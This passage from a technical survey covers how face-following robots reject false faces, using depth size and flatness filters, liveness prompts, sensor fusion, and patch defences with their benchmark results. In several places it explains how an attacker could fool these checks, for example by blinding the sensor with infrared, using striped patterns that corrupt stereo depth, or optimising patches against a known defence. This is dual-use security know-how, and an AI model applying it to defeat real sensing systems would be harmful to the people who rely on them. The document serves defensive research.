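where *w* is the width of the bounding box and *f* the focal length, both in pixels. For *f* = 600, a box 48 pixels wide at a measured distance of 1 m contains a face 8 cm wide. That is about half the width of an adult's face, so the program can reject it.

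Measuring distance also makes a print less dangerous if the program fails to reject it. A robot set to stay 1 m away stops 1 m from the print, whatever the size of the printed face. Kwolek's *A Real-Time Head Tracker Supporting Human Computer Interaction* describes a wheeled Pioneer robot with a stereo camera that followed people around a laboratory, typically for about 35 m, and aimed to stay 1.3 m behind them. The program also checked the distance and size of each detected face. Kwolek writes that this discards many false positives, but gives no count.

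A stereo camera has two lenses a distance *B* apart, each with a focal length of *f* pixels. A point at distance *Z* shifts by *d* = *fB*/*Z* pixels between the two images. If the program measures this shift with a small error *e*, the distance is wrong by about *Z*²*e*/(*fB*), and the calculated width is wrong by the fraction *Ze*/(*fB*). Suppose *f* is 600 pixels, *B* is 5 cm and *e* is a tenth of a pixel. At 4 m, the distance is then off by 5.3 cm, but the width is off by only 1.3%, or 2 mm for a face 15 cm wide, which is small enough for the size test to work.

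### Size limits in robot software

The older ROS package face_detector has this test built in. It runs OpenCV's Haar cascade and by default keeps a face only if it is between 10 and 50 cm wide and at most 8 m away. According to the package's ROS wiki page, this removes most of the cascade's false positives, but the page gives no numbers.

The program in Pantofaru's *faces.cpp* (2008) estimates a face's distance by taking the median depth in the middle half of its bounding box. The corners of the box usually include some background, and averaging a face at 1 m with a wall at 3 m would give a meaningless distance. The program ignores pixels without a valid depth measurement, and a single valid pixel is enough for it to run the test. It then checks only width and distance, so a life-size photograph passes.

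Pantofaru later argued for the approach with two colleagues in *Using depth information to improve face detection* (Burgin, Pantofaru and Smart, 2011). They maintain that depth and context help a robot find frontal faces, and call their results encouraging but preliminary.

In an earlier study, *Faster and more accurate face detection on mobile robots using geometric constraints*, Dixon, Heckel and colleagues (2007) used the measurements before detection to skip every part of the search where a face would have an impossible size or position. With the ROS limits and *f* = 600, for example, a face 2 m away must be between 30 and 150 pixels wide. A cascade that enlarges its window by a quarter each time then needs about eight window sizes instead of 14. Dixon and colleagues report 85% less computation and "three times fewer false positives", which presumably means a third as many. Because the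 check saves more time than it takes, even a robot with a slow computer can use it.

A programmer can't simply install the old package on a new robot, though, because ROS's package index lists no version for newer releases such as Humble and Jazzy. The code was last updated in February 2021.

### What the filters removed from ordinary scenes

*Effective and precise face detection based on color and depth data* (Nanni, Lumini and colleagues, 2014) tests three filters on 233 pictures containing 251 upright frontal faces. The pictures were taken with Microsoft's Kinect depth camera or came from collections of hand gestures. Many show people working, walking or chatting on a university campus, often unaware of the camera. A Haar cascade first searched the pictures at a loose setting that accepts a face after only two overlapping detections. One filter then removed boxes without skin colour, another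 removed faces smaller than 12.5 cm or larger than 30 cm, and the last removed surfaces that were too flat or too uneven.

| Filters | Real faces found, of 251 | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 1,063 |
| Size | 239 | 310 |
| Size and flatness | 238 | 212 |
| Size, skin and flatness | 238 | 143 |

The size filter removed 71% of the false detections and lost one real face. Making the cascade itself stricter worked much less well. When the researchers required four overlapping detections and used no filters, the cascade still made 193 false detections and found only 221 faces. They chose the filter settings by hand and don't describe using a separate set of pictures to do so, which may have made the results look better than they should.

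These false detections were accidents, such as a pattern of leaves or a shadow on a pair of jeans. Accidental faces can be any size, so a size limit catches most of them. But somebody who prints a face can choose its size. The study didn't test printed faces, so we can't infer from the 71% how often the filter would catch them.

The size filter also helps a neural detector. In *Coupling RetinaFace and Depth Information to Filter False Positives*, Nanni, Brahnam and colleagues (2023) enlarged the collection to 549 pictures with 614 faces and widened the limits to between 7.5 and 45 cm. At a threshold of 0.5, RetinaFace made 227 false detections without the filter and 111 with it, and the filter again removed only one real face. Adding the remaining filters removed another 26 false detections but also 13 real faces, so the researchers recommend using the size filter alone.

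Some of those 227 errors may have been detections of real people, such as those in profile. The reference set contained only upright, frontal faces, and a detection counted as false if an eye position was off by more than 35% of the distance between the eyes. False detections fell less, from 305 to 230, for a 3 MB detector from the YOLO family, the kind of network a cheap robot could run.

The three sets of limits would treat printed faces differently.

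| Printed face | ROS package, 10–50 cm | Nanni 2014, 12.5–30 cm | Nanni 2023, 7.5–45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy on a scarf, 3 cm | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Small print, 8 cm | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Life-size portrait, 15 cm | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Shirt print, 30 cm | accepted | just accepted | accepted |
| Poster, 150 cm | rejected | rejected | rejected |

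Narrow limits on face size stop more prints, but a high lower limit could make the robot ignore small children. The right limits also depend on the detector, because some networks draw the box tightly around the face while others include the hair. A programmer should probably measure real faces with the robot's detector before setting the limits.

### Telling a sheet of paper from a head

A life-size print passes any sensible size limit, so the program has to detect it by its flatness. On a real face, the nose is several centimetres closer to the camera than the ears. The simplest measure of this relief is the standard deviation of the depth values inside the box. The following examples assume a standard deviation of 2 cm for a real face.

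This measure fails when the print is at an angle to the camera. If a flat print of width *W* is turned by an angle θ, one edge is *W* sin θ farther away than the other, and the standard deviation of its depth is *W* sin θ/√12. For a print 15 cm wide turned by 30 degrees, that is 2.2 cm, slightly more than for the real face. The print is still recognisable as a face at that angle, so a detector may well accept it. Fitting a plane to the depth values and measuring only how far they depart from it fixes this, because a flat print then scores close to zero at any angle.

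The stereo camera in the earlier example has a depth error of 0.3 cm at 1 m, and the error grows with the square of the distance. If the error varies randomly from pixel to pixel, a flat sheet looks rougher the farther away it is, and fitting a plane doesn't solve this. The next table adds this noise to both surfaces.

| Distance | Measured spread, flat print | Measured spread, real face |
|---|---|---|
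| 1 m | 0.3 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 2 m | 1.3 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 3 m | 3.0 cm | 3.6 cm |
| 4 m | 5.3 cm | 5.7 cm |

A program that rejects anything with less than 1.5 cm of measured depth variation catches the print at 1 and 2 m but accepts it at 3 m. Averaging 25 frames would divide random noise by five and reduce the variation measured for the print at 4 m to 1.1 cm, if nothing moves between frames. Averaging wouldn't remove errors that are the same in every frame, such as those from a badly calibrated lens.

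A robot that drives up to people can repeat the test as it gets closer and stop tracking a printed face when it arrives. If a robot can only turn its head, it can't repeat the test at closer range and may keep tracking a portrait across the room indefinitely.

Both of Nanni's studies separate the largest surface in the box from the rest, then use the plain standard deviation. The 2014 version accepts values from 0.15 to 4, and the 2023 version from 0.01 to 2. The papers don't give a unit, but centimetres would fit a face best, and would make the lower limits 1.5 mm and 0.1 mm. The example camera's noise exceeds 1.5 mm beyond 67 cm, and probably no affordable depth camera would measure a sheet of paper as flat to 0.1 mm. These filters may therefore have worked mainly by removing uneven things such as leaves. The researchers don't report how many rejected boxes were too flat and how many were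 too uneven.

The 2023 study also has a filter that checks the area around the face, since a head usually has a body below it and empty space around it. The program enlarges the box around the face and counts the pixels whose depth is within 50 cm of the face's, separately for the area below (*n*D) and for the rest (*n*U). It rejects the face if 3*n*D/*n*U is less than 0.8. The factor of 3 seems to be there because the upper area is about three times as large. A poster on a bare wall passes this filter, because all the pixels around the face are within 50 cm of its depth and the ratio is about 1. A filter that required empty space beside the head would reject the poster, but it would also reject a person leaning against the wall.

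Singh (2016), in *On Effective Human-Robot Interaction based on Recognition and Association*, wanted the small humanoid robot NAO to identify criminals, and built a depth test to stop people from fooling it with somebody else's face. Singh used NAO's stereo vision to measure the shift between the two images across the face, described each point by comparing it with its eight neighbours, and used standard statistical methods to classify the results as real or false faces. The pattern of relief is a better test than its total amount, because a tilted sheet and a face can have the same standard deviation of depth even though their shapes differ.

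### Curved prints, masks and mannequins

A print on clothing curves with the wearer's body. If the wearer's chest is roughly a cylinder with a radius of 20 cm, the edges of a printed face 30 cm wide lie 6.8 cm behind its middle. The standard deviation of its depth is about 2 cm, the same as the value assumed for a real face. Subtracting a plane doesn't help, since the curve remains.

On the T-shirt photographs, even the best depth-based check had an error rate of 12.5%, which is too high for a robot to rely on it alone. Ibsen and colleagues say the wearer can fool depth-based checks by pushing a hand or an object under the cloth to give it a more convincing shape, but they didn't measure how often this works.

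A sheet of paper can bend in only one direction at a time without creasing or tearing, so a portrait wrapped around a pillar still has straight vertical lines. A real face curves both from side to side and from top to bottom. A program could therefore also fit a cylinder, instead of a plane, to the depth measurements and reject anything that fits too well. This needs cleaner measurements than the flatness test, and a face printed on stretchy cloth over a hand would still pass.

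A mask has the size and relief of a face, so it passes every test of this kind. A worn mask does little harm if the robot follows anybody, because there is a living person behind it, but the same mask on a coat stand is a false face. A robot that follows only its owner depends on face recognition to reject a mask of the owner. Ibsen and colleagues cite studies in which rigid or flexible masks fooled most of the tested recognition algorithms in more than 78% of attempts. Custom silicone masks of eight people fooled two commercial systems in at most 28.2% of attempts when the systems were set to mistake one pair of strangers in a thousand for the same person. The systems rejected the masks when set to one pair in ten thousand.

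A mannequin is even harder for a depth camera to tell from a person, since its head also sits on a body of the right height with empty space around it. More precise measurements wouldn't help much, because the shape is correct. A robot working in a clothes shop would need evidence of warmth, breathing or movement.

### When the depth measurement is missing or wrong

Many depth cameras project infrared light and measure either the pattern it makes or the time it takes to return. Sunlight contains a lot of infrared, which can drown out the projected light. A stereo camera that uses ordinary light works in sunshine, but it needs enough light and visible detail to match its two images. Kwolek notes that stereo gives poor results on surfaces with little texture and good ones on faces, which are rich in detail. A printed photograph has that detail too, so stereo should measure it about as well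 as it measures a person, but a few marker lines on white paper give the camera much less to match.

Some cameras combine the methods. The Intel RealSense D435, which Ibsen and colleagues used to record the T-shirts, has two depth sensors, an infrared projector and a range of up to 10 m. When sunlight washes out the projected pattern, such a camera can still estimate depth by matching whatever texture the scene has between the two sensors' images.

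There is little evidence on how these checks perform in bad conditions. The 2014 pictures include outdoor scenes at different times of day, but Nanni and colleagues give no separate results for those scenes. They later added artificial fog to the colour pictures, which reduced the share of faces that RetinaFace found from 95.9% to 87.5%. The size filter still cut false detections from 219 to 132. But they left the depth maps clear, whereas real fog would also scatter a depth camera's infrared light.

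The programmer has to decide what the robot does with a face that has no depth measurement. The ROS package drops it by default. Its wiki page shows an example in which poor lighting left a detected box without enough depth information. Dropping these faces rejects prints, but a robot that loses its depth measurements in the sun would ignore everyone. The package can instead publish such faces with only their position in the image, but then it accepts any print whenever the depth camera fails.

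An attacker can exploit either choice by causing the failure. A strong infrared lamp might blind the sensor as the sun does, and the robot would then either stop responding to people or accept prints again. Falsifying the measurement is harder but would be more useful to the attacker, because the calculated width is proportional to the measured distance. For instance, repeating stripes can cause errors in stereo matching because they look alike. In the example camera, a point 1 m away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the program matches the wrong stripe and gets 20 pixels, it calculates a distance of 1.5 m, and the 8 cm face becomes 12 cm wide and passes the ROS limits.

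Adding a different kind of distance sensor, such as sonar or a laser scanner, would expose many such errors, because the attacker would have to fool both sensors in the same way. A robot without a second sensor can still limit the damage by turning its head towards any face the detector finds, but driving towards a face only while it has a plausible distance measurement.

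## Checking for life, other senses and tampered image regions

A mask or a mannequin passes a depth test because it is shaped like a head. To reject it, a robot needs to detect something only a living person does, such as blinking or responding to a request. Engineers mostly developed such tests for logins and door locks, where the user stands close to the camera and wants to get in.

### Blinks, prompts and pulse

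The simplest test is to wait for a blink, although a video of somebody blinking would also pass. Suppose a person blinks 15 times a minute at random moments. The chance of seeing no blink within *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/4), which is 37% after 4 seconds and 5% after 12. To accept 95% of people, the robot would have to watch each person for 12 seconds. It would also need a clear view of their eyelids. With the focal length of 600 pixels used in earlier examples, an eye opening 1 cm high covers six pixels at 1 m but two at 3 m.

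Singh, who built the depth test for the small humanoid NAO, also gave the robot a test that a recorded video should fail. NAO asks the person to open or close their eyes and mouth in a random sequence. The program looks for eyes where they should be on the face and treats them as closed if it finds none. It treats the mouth as open if it finds the colour of teeth. The person counts as alive if they respond correctly to every prompt.

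If each prompt is one of four equally likely combinations, a video has a one in 64 chance of matching three prompts in a row. Singh expects attackers to replay a video until the system accepts it, and 44 attempts would give them an even chance of getting through. The program therefore has to limit attempts. A limit wouldn't stop an attacker who can animate a portrait on a tablet in response to the prompts.

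Singh tried five attacks: a video, an intact photograph, and photographs with the eyes, the mouth or both cut out. Only the photograph with both cut out passed, since the attacker can move their own eyes and mouth behind the holes. Singh argues that face recognition would then reject the attacker, because the picture lacks the owner's most distinctive features. In a check with pictures of 65 people, blacking out such features made recognition fail about 75% of the time. A robot that follows anyone doesn't use face recognition, so it would lack this protection.

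Two standard error rates describe how well such tests work. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as real people, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people it rejects. Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack, because an attacker will choose the type that works best. Singh's liveness test stopped four types out of five but still does badly by that measure. Singh also does not report how many trials were run. An attack that failed in five out of five trials could still have a true success rate as high as 45%.

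The second rate, BPCER, matters more in daily use because a robot sees far more real faces than printed ones. The best of the older checks on the T-shirt portraits had a BPCER of 18.5% at an APCER of 5%. At those rates, a lobby robot that sees 1,000 real faces and ten printed ones a day would refuse 185 people and nine or ten prints, so about 95% of its refusals would be mistakes.

A camera can also detect a pulse. Each heartbeat sends more blood into the skin of the face, which then absorbs a little more light, especially green. A program averages the green values over the skin in each frame and looks for a regular rhythm. Suppose the pulse changes the brightness by 0.2 grey levels, and each pixel has random noise of 1.5 levels, as McCoyd and Wagner measured for their webcam. Averaging *n* pixels divides the noise by √*n*. The noise falls to 0.02 levels with 5,000 skin pixels at 1 m, and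 to 0.06 levels with about 560 at 3 m.

Movement is a bigger obstacle than pixel noise, at least in this example. A slight turn of the head under a lamp can change the brightness by several levels, and a robot that drives or turns adds its own movement. The program also needs a steady view for at least five seconds or so to capture several heartbeats.

A person logging in holds still at arm's length and waits because they want access, but a robot has to decide whether to look at somebody walking past three metres away who hasn't asked for anything. It can't tell everyone in the room to open their mouth before it turns its head, and a person who doesn't hear or understand the prompt would fail the check. A more practical rule would be to let the robot look at any face, but require a sign of life before it drives up to somebody or hands something over.

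### When two cues agree

A robot can check a face without asking for anything if it has another source of evidence. Perses, the home improvement store robot of Wilhelm and colleagues, combined skin colour with distance. It measured distance with sonar, which times the echo of a sound pulse, but it didn't listen for voices. For each point in a 360-degree picture, the program multiplied the skin-colour value by a weight

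*w* = 1 − *d*/2,

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest object in that direction. Beyond 2 m, the weight was zero.

Because the two cues are multiplied, a point needs both to score well. A perfect skin-colour match at 1.5 m scores 0.25, while a match half as good at 0.5 m scores 0.375. To save time, the program calculated this product at only 500 sample points instead of all 76,320 pixels. In each round it moved the points slightly at random, kept more of those with high scores and dropped those with low scores, so the points gathered on the user's face.

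The sonar weight depended only on direction, so a portrait on a distant wall above a nearby shelf would probably have received the same weight as the shelf.

Perses then turned its head, zoomed in and looked for a face, switching to another target if it found none for a certain time. The wait was necessary because its face detector found only 57% of faces in pictures from the store. If the results were independent, three looks would find 92% of people, though each extra look also adds a chance of a false detection. In a published sequence of 11 pictures, the robot kept following its user while other people came closer, and the face detector made false detections in two of the pictures. Wilhelm and colleagues give no error rate for the whole system.

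An example with invented rates shows what a second cue does.

| What the robot sees | Face detector accepts | Second cue accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Real person | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Skin-toned portrait held nearby | 95% | 98% | 93.1% |

Requiring both cues cuts false acceptances of ordinary objects to a tenth, but raises the share of people the robot misses from 10% to 14.5%. The figures for both cues assume that the two results are independent within each row. In general, the chance that both accept is

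*P*(both) = *P*(face) × *P*(second cue, given a face).

The last factor is small for accidental faces, because few objects that happen to look like a face are also skin-coloured and nearby, but it is almost 1 for the portrait, which supplies both cues. The robot therefore gains almost no protection against the portrait and still loses the extra people.

A second cue works better if a picture can't supply it. Current software from PAL Robotics, a broader successor to Perses, matches faces with bodies and voices, but it still accepts a face without a voice. A thermal camera would help against paper on a wall, which is at room temperature, but it would help less against a printed shirt because the wearer's body is warm.

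An attacker can also fool two sensors with one object. The survey by Li and colleagues lists a 2026 attack by Zhu and colleagues in which a garment carries separate patterns for visible and thermal cameras and fools detectors of both kinds. The attack is white-box, meaning that it relies on knowledge of the detectors' internals, so a second sensor may still help against someone who knows little about the robot.

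### Rejecting unfamiliar images on iCub

A programmer can make the robot reject images unlike its training images instead of adding a sensor. Melis, Demontis and colleagues tested this idea in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), using the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which recognises objects, not faces. A pre-trained network turns a picture of an object into 4,096 numbers, called features. A simple classifier for each known object then scores these features, and the system chooses the object with the highest score. People can teach iCub new objects by retraining only the classifiers, which takes far less computing than retraining the network.

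To make iCub mistake an object for a chosen object *k*, the attack raises

Ω(*x*) = *f*ₖ(*x*) − max *f*ₗ(*x*), over all *l* ≠ *k*,

where *x* is the picture and *f*ₖ the score for object *k*. It follows the gradient of Ω while keeping the total change to the pixels below a set limit. To cause any mistake at all, it lowers Ω for the correct object instead. The attacker can also restrict the changes to one area. In one example, Melis and colleagues altered only the label in a picture of a detergent bottle, imitating a sticker.

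Many earlier attacks stopped at the smallest change that caused an error, which leaves the picture just past the model's decision boundary. This attack uses all the change it is allowed to make the model's confidence in the wrong answer as high as possible, so it is a harder test for a defence.

The defence used classifiers whose scores fall as features move away from the training examples. If no object gets a score above zero, iCub rejects the picture and can ask a person what it shows. Melis and colleagues call this a reject option. The defence adds little computation because the large network stays the same.

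They tested the defence on 2,800 pictures of 28 objects, and on 700 pictures of seven easier ones. In most tests, the reject option made accuracy fall more slowly as the permitted change grew, so the attacker had to alter the picture more to get the same result. A stricter threshold, which made each classifier miss 5% more pictures of its own object, helped further but also caused more errors on unaltered pictures.

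The attack still succeeded when the picture was changed enough, because its features became indistinguishable from those of the wrong object. Melis and colleagues traced this to the network, so new classifiers at the end can't fix it. They altered pictures by a distance of 10, which is like changing 100 pixel values by one unit each. Random changes of that size moved the features by 0.022 on average, while changes along the gradient moved them by 2.386, about a hundred times as far.

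The researchers altered only image files. They cite earlier work to argue that printing and photographing a pattern makes no important difference, but in later measurements, printed patches lost about three quarters or more of their effect.

On a face-following robot, a reject option might catch something like McCoyd and Wagner's dotted patterns, whose features may lie far from those of ordinary faces. It is unlikely to catch a good portrait, because its features lie close to those of real faces. The robot also can't refer every doubtful face to a person. The survey by Li and colleagues lists 16 defences for machine vision, including the one for iCub, and names no face detector as a target. Four of the 16 deal with fog or haze.

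### Finding and removing a patch

Some defences try to remove the suspicious part of an image before the detector processes it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such methods using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The patches in the main tests hide people from person detectors. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised average precision from 31% to 76% or 77%.

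One of the three, PAD, is far too slow for a robot. It takes about 30 seconds per image, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records 900 more frames in that time. PAD also did worse than many of the other methods on 540 frames filmed with printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches. On a robot, that error would erase the image of the person the robot is supposed to follow.

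Patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog, were harder to remove. Against two types of them, six defences raised average precision by at most 13 percentage points, and one defence lowered it by 6 points in one case. But these patches were also weaker attacks. They left average precision above 70% without any defence, compared with 34% to 44% for three other types, so there was less to restore. Training on a wider range of patches helped some defences more than others. Against a type of patch missing from the training set, a defence called SAC improved from 4% to 71%, while another, AD-YOLO, improved only from 18% to 22%.

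*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for the small computers that robots use. It cuts the image into overlapping pieces and measures how well the pixel values in each piece predict those in its neighbours. This measure is unusually high for pieces that overlap a patch. A set of decision trees then picks out the pieces easiest to separate from the rest, and the program removes much of their detail.

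The researchers ran PatchBlock on two Nvidia Jetson boards, where the main processor cleans images while the graphics processor runs the detector. They report that, in the best case, it restored 77% of a model's accuracy under attack. Running the two steps in parallel maintains the frame rate but doesn't remove the delay, since each frame must be cleaned before detection. If cleaning took 60 milliseconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would move about 8 cm in that time.

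As published, the program also treats a fixed share of the pieces as suspicious, even when the image has no patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report little loss on clean images overall. But in a bare corridor, a real face might be the most unusual thing in view, and blurring it could make the robot lose the person.

### Training a detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. For each training picture, a program computes the alteration that currently causes the largest error, and then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

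minimise over *θ*: E[max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)].

Here *θ* stands for the network's weights, *x* for a picture, *δ* for the alteration, *y* for the correct boxes and *L* for the error. The trained network is the same size as before, so the method adds no delay on the robot.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added faint noise to the whole picture and placed strong patches at random spots on about half of the objects, using only the parts where the gradient was largest. They reused gradient calculations to keep the computation needed for training close to normal. The table shows average precision for a person detector, Faster R-CNN, against attackers who knew the defence.

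| Test | Ordinary training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Patch on the person | 37.3% | 77.6% |
| First clothing pattern | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| Second clothing pattern | 0.3% | 56.4% |

The method lowered the result on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point. The gains against clothing are more surprising, because training used only small patches and faint noise, not patterns that cover the whole body. On another detector, FCOS, the method improved the result against patches from 53.9% to only 58.0%. The researchers didn't test the YOLO family, which some robots use for faces.

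PBCAT trains a detector to keep finding people who carry a patch, so it might help a robot that loses track of patched faces. It doesn't train the detector to reject false faces. To do that, a programmer would have to add patterns to the background and label them as non-faces, much as Machado and colleagues did for the cascade.

### Guarantees from masking

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that holds for every patch up to a given size. Many of them cover parts of the image with masks. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and high, and a patch can be up to 32 pixels across. A mask 64 pixels across, moved in steps of at most 33 pixels, needs six positions in each direction, which gives 36 masked copies of the image. Wherever the patch is, the mask covers it completely in at least one copy.

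The program runs the network on all the masked copies and compares the answers. *CertMask* (2025) describes a way to choose masks that keeps the answer correct despite a patch, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead presents HiCert, a method that guarantees a warning for every harmful patched version of a certified image, which is called certified detection. HiCert can also certify images whose masked copies get different labels, which earlier methods couldn't.

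In the example, the network has to process 36 copies of every frame. A robot that normally analyses 30 frames a second would manage fewer than one. To allow for two patches, the program would need over 600 combinations of masks. Zheng and colleagues also tested two certified defences for object detectors. On images with one patch, both reached an average precision of about 69% with the YOLOv3 detector, compared with 87% for NutNet, which offers no guarantee.

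Masking also cannot distinguish a printed face from a real one, because covering either makes the detection disappear. Comparing detections with and without the mask can reveal a patch that changes how the detector responds to something else in the image, but not a picture that the detector responds to directly.

### Why a photograph passes

The other patch defences also have little to detect in an ordinary photograph. They check for unusual texture, abrupt changes between pixels, or a resemblance to known patches, and a portrait has the texture of a face. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the usual labelling rules allow a printed portrait to be labelled as a face, and relabelling portraits as background would probably make the detector miss real faces.

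A defence against photographs must distinguish real objects from pictures of them. The closest example in the survey by Li and colleagues is GhostBusters (2020), which uses four networks to examine different visual features of a detected object. It was designed for projected images of objects, not printed faces.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that runs before the detector becomes part of the system under attack. If *D* is the cleaning step, the attacker can optimise the patch for the score *S*(*D*(image)) instead of *S*(image) to find one that survives cleaning. FlyTrap does much the same by shaping its umbrella pattern to pass the PercepGuard check. Two sets of tests on Faster R-CNN suggest how much this matters. Zheng and colleagues used patches that were not designed around the defence, while Li and colleagues designed theirs to defeat it.

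| Defence | Average precision, defence ignored | Average precision, defence targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| AD-YOLO | 72.8% | 39.0% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |

The two teams used different patches and pictures, so the size of each drop is only a rough guide. But the ranking changes almost completely. LGS, which smooths areas with abrupt changes between pixels, goes from one of the best defences to worse than no defence. An attacker can get past it by making the patch smoother. Jedi holds up much better, probably because it looks for dense, unpredictable detail. Zheng and colleagues argue that patches need such detail to work, so removing it also weakens the patch.

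In their own tests, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD resisted informed attackers well. They attribute this partly to PAD's large internal network, which makes it hard to optimise an attack using gradients. This protection is limited, because McCoyd and Wagner's search needed only the detector's yes-or-no output, not gradients. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, which would limit such a search to 120 attempts an hour on one computer, but a defence fast enough for a robot would also let an attacker test patterns quickly.
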